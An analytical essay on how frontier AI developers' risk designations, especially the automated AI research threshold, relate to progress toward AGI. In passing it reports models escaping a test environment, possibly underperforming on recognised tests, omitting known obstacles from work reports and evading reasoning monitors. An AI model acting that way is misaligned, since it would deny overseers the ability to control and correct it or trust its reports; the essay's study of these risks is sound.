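Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the debate over AGI distracts people from nearer dangers. People disagree about what counts as AGI, and most definitions set a high bar, so sceptics can dismiss catastrophic risks as vague or distant. But a model that is strong in biology can help someone cause biological harm even if it is poor at everything else, and the same is true of large cyber attacks. Since AI progress is uneven, Transformer expects the first society-wide dangers to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

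A machine may also reach a goal without the skills a person would use. Early chess programs beat grandmasters by examining vastly more positions, even though the grandmasters probably had better judgement. Go programs became stronger than any professional but still had a weakness that an amateur could exploit. A gap in an AI system's abilities is therefore reassuring only if the harm requires the missing ability. GPT-5's inability to store memories would hinder an attack that takes months, unless the attacker kept notes and gave them back to the model.

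ChatGPT agent and Deep Think are partial evidence for this argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections against biological misuse before these models matched people at all ordinary tasks. But both were among the strongest general models of their time, so they don't show that a model that is mediocre outside biology can reach a high risk tier.

General skills also contributed to the danger. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on biology tasks that required little searching, but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. That skill is also useful for market research and legal questions. An improvement in general ability can therefore bring a model closer to a dangerous threshold even if its developer never trained it for that domain. This makes general progress a reason to test a model again, even though human-level ability is a poor threshold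 for risk.

The strongest case for watching general ability is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Transformer accepts that this risk depends on AGI. To evade human control for long, a system would probably have to understand its situation, make plans, hide its actions, obtain computing power and respond to attempts to stop it. Failure at any of these could expose it. In the invented example, this would be like a threshold that requires good scores in six or seven families at once, so the system's weaknesses would provide protection.

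In Google DeepMind's tests, Deep Think was good enough at biology to cause concern, but it failed most of the challenges in understanding its own situation and acting unnoticed. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached either critical capability level (CCL) for deceptive alignment.

Transformer's concession may still go too far. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they mainly needed hacking skill and persistence. Skill at teaching or visual puzzles would have made little difference. This was a temporary failure of control. A system would need many more abilities to resist people permanently, though it might not need every ability on a list that defines AGI.

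Some economic risks depend more clearly on breadth. A model that excels at one task can disrupt one occupation, as AI has already done to translators, according to Transformer. AI would have to do many kinds of work well to replace workers across much of the economy. Morris and colleagues therefore expect broad economic disruption at the Expert AGI level. The risk tiers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't cover job losses, so a capability ladder probably gives better warning of them.

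### How large the gap is in 2026

OpenAI's models now have high ratings in more categories than ChatGPT agent did. In August 2026, OpenAI treated new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, its models for everyday ChatGPT conversations, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported their ratings:

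| OpenAI model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

OpenAI's leading model is thus at least High in every category the company tracks, so it is no longer an example of a model with one dangerous strength and low ratings elsewhere. Scores on general tests have risen too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, ChatGPT agent scored 41.6% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% in September 2026, according to the Dukakis Institute.

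The ratings have not risen in step with general ability. Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI's top cybersecurity rating went from below High to Critical, while its top biology rating stayed at High. This is partly because each tier covers a wide range of ability, so a model can improve a great deal after reaching High without reaching Critical.

Biological ability may also have improved more slowly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found some results better and others worse than those of earlier models, with no clear jump in biological ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted a slight decline on OpenAI's tests for High biological ability and a small gain on its tests for Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that either model deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not certain, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately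 underperform.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also show that biology and cybersecurity ratings are a poor guide to a model's general ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommended Astra for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. The two models have the same ratings in biology and cybersecurity, and differ only in their rating for AI self-improvement.

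Risk tiers are even less reliable for comparing the general ability of models from different companies. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Claude Fable 5.1 also did better on Humanity's Last Exam, with 65.0%. Yet only Astra has a Critical rating for cybersecurity, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

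Google's models come closest to the invented example, in which the weak areas improve and the risk tier stays the same. Gemini 3 Pro no longer had Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakness at visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off a cyber alert in 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, reports that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but was still below the CCL. Google DeepMind revised its CCLs between the two alerts, so they may not mark exactly the same level of hacking ability.

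## What a risk designation says about progress toward AGI

A model can reach a high risk tier without general ability, but the designation may be evidence of general progress, because a model that improves at most tasks often improves at dangerous ones too. The strength of that evidence depends on how the developer reached its decision. Anthropic published unusually detailed results in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 protections.

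### The tests of Claude Opus 4

The threshold covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with only basic technical training. Anthropic measured that help against the tools available in 2023. It focused on biological weapons and relied on government partners to assess the other kinds.

The most direct test was an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans:

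| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. The wide spread in the scores supports that caution. If the ± figures mark the plausible range of each average, the true score without Claude could be as low as 12%, which would make the uplift more than 5, or as high as 38%, which would make it less than 2.

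Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the upper limit, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%, which nobody could reach if scores stop at 100%. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical mistakes.

Other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Line Anthropic had set | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
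| Long virology task 1 | No concern below 50%, ASL-3 above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing viable DNA that evades screening | Success at both for one pathogen | Failed | Failed |

Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task and between the two lines on the other. On the questions about biological weapons, it did slightly worse than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the new models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

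### Why the step was precautionary

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. This was enough to require ASL-3 under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), even though Anthropic had not concluded that the model could provide such help.

Yet the company had committed to this step earlier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after the launch of Sonnet 3.7, which stayed at ASL-2, staff decided to protect the next frontier model to the ASL-3 standard even if they had not yet shown that it was necessary. They wanted the protections working before they needed them, and expected to have to refine them in use. The policy allowed Anthropic to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model required.

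Outsiders therefore can't tell whether lower scores would have kept Opus 4 at ASL-2. The tests did matter for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4. Its uplift was close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53 under the same grading rules, and Anthropic left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests used by eight developers and thought Anthropic was largely justified. They did not find strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but the test results suggested the danger was plausible, and none of the tests could rule it out. Written tests also leave out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, two obstacles that sceptics emphasise.

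### What changed, and how the press read it

Most users would have noticed little, because the classifiers Anthropic added blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards and let an attacker extract help over many steps. It was not trying to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

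Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a requirement that two people authorise access to them and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are so large that stealing them would take either a long time or a noticeable amount of bandwidth. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

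Much of the press treated ASL-3 as a rating of the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was "categorizing" Opus 4 under ASL-3, although since October 2024 the label had referred only to safeguards. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) took the move as a sign of "just how powerful and potentially dangerous modern AI systems have become". Both outlets mentioned that Anthropic was uncertain. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* stated more clearly that the company had not yet found a need for such strict controls.

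Techzim had some grounds for its reading, since Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor on several biology tests. But Anthropic (2025) later determined that Opus 4 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, which is more closely tied to general ability than biology is.

### The label after Opus 4

After placing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic turned to the next tier, and in August 2025 it tested Claude Opus 4.1 to rule out ASL-4, alongside some further ASL-3 tests. Since Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, its system cards have instead reported on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, much as the threshold for Opus 4 did, and CB-2 covers help with new ones.

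| Model | Known weapons | New weapons or help for expert programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not ruled out | Far below the threshold |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but much less clear than before |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, later in 2026 | Reached | Not reached, with some uncertainty |

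Anthropic's language about known weapons has become firmer. The company "treated" Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as having the ability, but judged that Mythos 5.1 actually has it. Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use, still has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The judgement about new weapons has become harder to make. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet placed it below CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the company's conclusion depended mostly on tests run by people, in which the models had failed to show good strategic judgement or produce expert-level ideas. Those are sensible things to look for, but assessing them leaves more room for opinion than a test score does.

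The biological tier of Anthropic's models rose in May 2025 and didn't rise again for a year and a half. It distinguishes Opus 4 from Sonnet 3.7 but not from Mythos 5.1.

### What else can move a designation

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, so Opus 4's higher score added little information. As more tests become saturated, the developer loses its evidence that a model is safe, and may place the model in a higher tier without any sudden gain in ability.

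In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its preset capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but it often could not establish whether they had crossed them. The company had hoped to use each crossing to persuade governments and other developers to act, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case.

Tests of AI research ability had the same problem. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 4.6 below the threshold was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic called such assessments more subjective than it would like.

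When the evidence is this unclear, the designation can depend on how cautious the company is. Opus 4's result in the uplift trial was 2.53, so it would have passed if Anthropic had applied its limit of 2.8 mechanically. Another company with the same result could reasonably keep its model in its existing risk tier.

The state of the safeguards also matters, because a designation can delay a launch if the protections aren't ready but is much less of an obstacle once they are. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that higher thresholds had been reached, because doing so could require very costly protections or even a pause. Safeguards can also delay a model without a new designation. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could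 catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause alone doesn't show which tier the next model would be in.

A developer can also reword a threshold between one model and the next. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the higher weapons threshold covered models that could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources and its own experts. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic last revised this threshold on May 26, 2026, weeks before it rated Mythos 5. Any comparison of that rating with an earlier one also has to account for the change in definition.

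Finally, a company can change which dangers its policy covers. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds and added sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings. The sabotage threshold depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what it can access, so a model could cross it because Anthropic gave it access to more sensitive work, even if its abilities stayed the same. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that cyber risks were still missing from the core threats in the company's August 2026 assessment.

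### How much to infer

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how these other causes weaken a designation as a sign of general progress. Let F mean that general AI progress has been fast, S that it has been slow, and D that a developer announces a designation:

P(F | D) = P(D | F) × P(F) / [P(D | F) × P(F) + P(D | S) × P(S)]

In an invented example, a reader thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. The chance of a biological designation is 80% if progress is fast. It is still 60% if progress is slow, because saturated tests and caution would often lead to a designation anyway. Seeing a designation then raises the reader's estimate that progress is fast from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or 57%.

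A threshold tied to AI research could be more informative. To cross one, a model would probably have to write software, plan experiments, interpret results and recover from mistakes, and it is unlikely to do all of this if general progress is slow. If a designation has a 60% chance under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow, it raises the estimated probability of fast progress from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. This designation is less likely than the biological one in either case, but it is better evidence because it is six times as likely under fast progress as under slow.

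| Threshold | Chance of a designation if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Estimate after a designation | Estimate after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| AI research | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| No threshold in the policy | 0% | 0% | – | 50% |

The same method shows that a designation is weaker evidence of fast progress if the developer also makes designations as a precaution. Suppose tests would clearly demonstrate a dangerous ability 40% of the time under fast progress and 10% under slow. If the developer makes a designation only on such evidence, the announcement raises the estimated probability of fast progress from 50% to 80%. If it also designates 60% of the remaining models because it can't rule the ability out, the chance of a designation becomes 76% under fast progress and 64% under slow. An announcement that gives no reason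 then raises the estimate only to 54%.

Once one model is in a tier, its more capable successors will almost certainly be in it too, whether progress is fast or slow, so their designations add very little evidence about the pace of progress. If five models in a row entered the biological tier, counting each designation as new evidence would overstate the estimate, raising it to 81%.

### How to read the next announcement

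1. Start with the domain. A biological or cyber designation is usually weak evidence of progress toward AGI. One for AI research can be much stronger.

2. Find out whether the developer demonstrated the ability or merely could not rule it out. "Precautionary", "treat as" and "cannot rule out" are signs of the latter, as with Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. A developer may also be making a forecast. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its AI research threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported.

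3. Check which version of the policy applied and whether the threshold changed since the last model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes since the previous one near the beginning.

4. Compare a model with others from the same company. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable overall as Opus 4, but could not tell how it would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini.

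The absence of a designation needs the same scrutiny. If a policy has no threshold for a danger, no model can be designated for it, so the reader's estimate should stay at 50%. The absence is similarly uninformative if the developer hasn't tested for the danger. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published information about biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A month later, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers, although Ho and Berg mention one that Meta had run for Llama 3.

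Even a developer that tests carefully may make a designation late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research.

The lack of a designation is more useful evidence when the developer has a clear threshold, runs demanding tests and publishes the scores, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4. In the biological example, the lack of a designation lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%, while a designation raises it only to 57%. When caution and saturated tests make designations common, it is more surprising for a model not to receive one.

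## The threshold for automated AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have an AI research threshold, which covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up the development of better AI. It comes closer to measuring general progress than their other thresholds because research draws on many skills at once. That is why, in the earlier probability example, a designation at this threshold was much stronger evidence of fast progress than a biological one. Faster AI research would also bring other dangers closer, and Anthropic warns in its policy that it could make all the other threats on its list "develop very quickly".

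Anthropic also defines its threshold partly by the speed of AI progress, without mentioning any weapon or attack. On November 10, 2026, the company disclosed that it had met the threshold. In a system card dated November 9, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it.

### Anthropic's two routes

The threshold formally covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, where it thinks models are probably strongest and their abilities are easier to measure.

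Version 3.4 of the policy has two routes to the threshold. In the replacement route, Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the acceleration route, AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI has automated some of the research. Anthropic would consider this to have happened if:

- it observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models;
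- automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or better productivity in general;
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Evaluators could check the replacement route by testing a single model. The acceleration route depends on a trend across many models, so a company can meet the threshold that way even if its best model is far from being able to replace the staff.

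### Two years of progress in one

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. In Anthropic's example, the baseline is a year in which the computing power used for training triples and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. The result is a ninefold "effective scaleup", equivalent to using nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate requires an 81-fold scaleup in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

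Because the gains multiply, the pace has to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

relative pace = ln(scaleup in one year) / ln(9)

An 81-fold scaleup gives a relative pace of 2, while an 18-fold one gives only 1.3.

If computing power still only triples in the year, algorithms would have to improve 81 / 3 = 27-fold, which would take three years at the old rate of threefold a year. Algorithmic progress must therefore triple in speed for overall AI progress to double in speed.

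Researchers' output has to grow by even more, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power are about equally important. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The model can be written as:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

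If the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Applied to Anthropic's ninefold example, the model gives these results:

| Research labour, compared with the baseline | Improvement in algorithms in a year | Effective scaleup in a year | Relative pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3× | 9× | 1.0 |
| 2× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
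| 4× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 9× | 27× | 81× | 2.0 |

Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up AI progress by only about 20%. The figures depend on the model. If labour had an exponent of one third instead of one half, doubling the pace of AI progress would take 27 times as much labour.

Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times as much, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, but considers much higher or lower figures plausible. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

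Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a thought experiment to show how large a fourfold productivity gain would be. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and trading them for technical staff who could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post called it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were already that useful.

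The amount of code engineers write is a poor substitute for such an estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that this implied researchers' effective output had more than doubled, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the modelling. In the table above, a doubling makes AI progress only 1.2 times as fast. By the third quarter of 2026, engineers' daily code output was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae's October report on an Anthropic securities filing, but AI progress had not sped up nearly as much.

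### How Anthropic changed the wording

In October 2024, Anthropic added an AI research threshold for models that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". It split these into two thresholds in March 2025. By April 2026, it had replaced the entry-level researcher standard with one that required a model to be able to stand in for the entire research staff.

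The acceleration route changed again between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, and version 3.4 in July:

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace must be double | The rate expected without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate observed without such help |
| If the trend continues, even greater acceleration | Could follow | Seems likely to follow |

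The difference matters if progress would otherwise slow down. Suppose a chip shortage would cut the yearly scaleup from 9-fold to 3-fold, but researchers' AI tools keep it at 9-fold. At 3-fold a year, a 9-fold scaleup would take two years, so AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been without those tools. That could have met the April definition but doesn't meet the July one, because AI is progressing no faster than before.

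Anthropic explained that such a trend might continue at the same pace, with AI's help offsetting whatever was slowing progress. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July wording suits that purpose but could leave a gap. In the example, half of the company's progress depends on AI, and its staff may struggle to check all that work even though the overall pace is normal. The AI research threshold would not cover such a company, though Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings might.

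### The August risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was its first attempt to show that its models were below the new threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

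The next risk report came out on August 14 and covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after the new wording took effect. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report described an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, as well as signs that AI was speeding up research. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic did not believe it had reached a doubling but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

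In the public version, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

The private version conveyed more doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

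METR had access to the private version and published its review on November 5. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the ninefold example, that is a scaleup of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was therefore accurate about the central estimate but misleading about how close the judgment was. METR found that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

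### What METR found inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed employees in about fifteen sessions and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

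METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
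| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The value 2 is well inside the confidence interval, so the benchmark data can't settle whether Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR offered two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

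METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would easily satisfy the requirement that automation account for a substantial part of a doubling. But if AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, other factors alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2. Anthropic's pace would then be 1.9 times its historical rate but only 1.6 times the rate expected without AI, and the policy requires a doubling on both comparisons.

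Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted study, concluded instead that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised by the result than many readers, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz also pointed out that steady progress with a single jump at Mythos could explain the scores of the released models alone. That explanation fails once the unreleased models are included.

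Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include METR's reasons for believing that AI is sustaining the faster pace, according to Cotra, and its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress again, according to Mowshowitz.

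Anthropic has a reasonable case for secrecy, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger. METR was also free to share its main conclusions about risk. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

Press coverage omitted some of METR's caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only capabilities on well-specified tasks and did not mean that Anthropic was releasing models or products twice as fast.

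### The determination of November 10

Anthropic announced its change of position in documents for investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for a planned public share sale, warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, Anthropic amended the filing to add that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration part of its threshold.

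In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It said the decision reflected "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not seem close to replacing the research staff. This judgment was about the pace of the company's research, and the policy lets Anthropic count progress it expects but has not yet observed.

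Zinner gives a good reason for allowing this. Benchmark scores lag behind research, because researchers must make their discoveries, use them to train a model, and then test it. By the time the scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is months old. A company that waits for the scores may strengthen its safeguards too late.

However, readers have little means of checking Anthropic's forecast that it will meet the conditions. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts of future models' results.

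### What Anthropic has done since

As of November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. It had not revised the policy by December 2, and its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

The policy describes what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold but sets no dates. One goal, called "eyes on everything", is to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Another is to make its own staff better at finding ways around the safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic also plans to check its models systematically for harmful tendencies, partly by examining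 their internal workings.

Some other duties depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version and let the reviewer publish an assessment. Since the November determination relied on future models, Anthropic could argue that it doesn't have a highly capable model yet. Its commitment to delay when it has a clear lead also covers a model the company "will imminently develop".

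Anthropic announced more concrete steps at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research.

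The 14-day wait directly addresses the danger behind the AI research threshold by giving staff time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. But two weeks is short compared with the months it takes to develop a model. The longer training delay may not achieve much either. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

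### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement requires a model to be as useful as a mid-career research assistant. This threshold is much easier to reach than Anthropic's, by either route. Even if such an assistant doubled every researcher's output, AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast in the simple model above.

| Developer | What has to happen | Position in late 2026 |
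|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models can replace the entire research staff | Mythos 5.2 not close |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles its pace, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | Met, based on expected progress |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as a mid-career assistant | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model fully automates AI research | No model designated |
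| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A model has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates | No significant speed-up reported in October |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can replace any Google team working on better AI, at a similar cost | Most code changes still needed people in October |

In the system card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had released externally that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting this instead of avoiding the question, but doubted that the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most.

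Two other findings in the system card make that doubt more serious. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A company that delegates research to a model depends on accurate reports of what went wrong, so these weaknesses become more dangerous as the model does more of the research.

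Google DeepMind's critical capability level for acceleration is closer to Anthropic's second route, though it doesn't specify a speed-up factor. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

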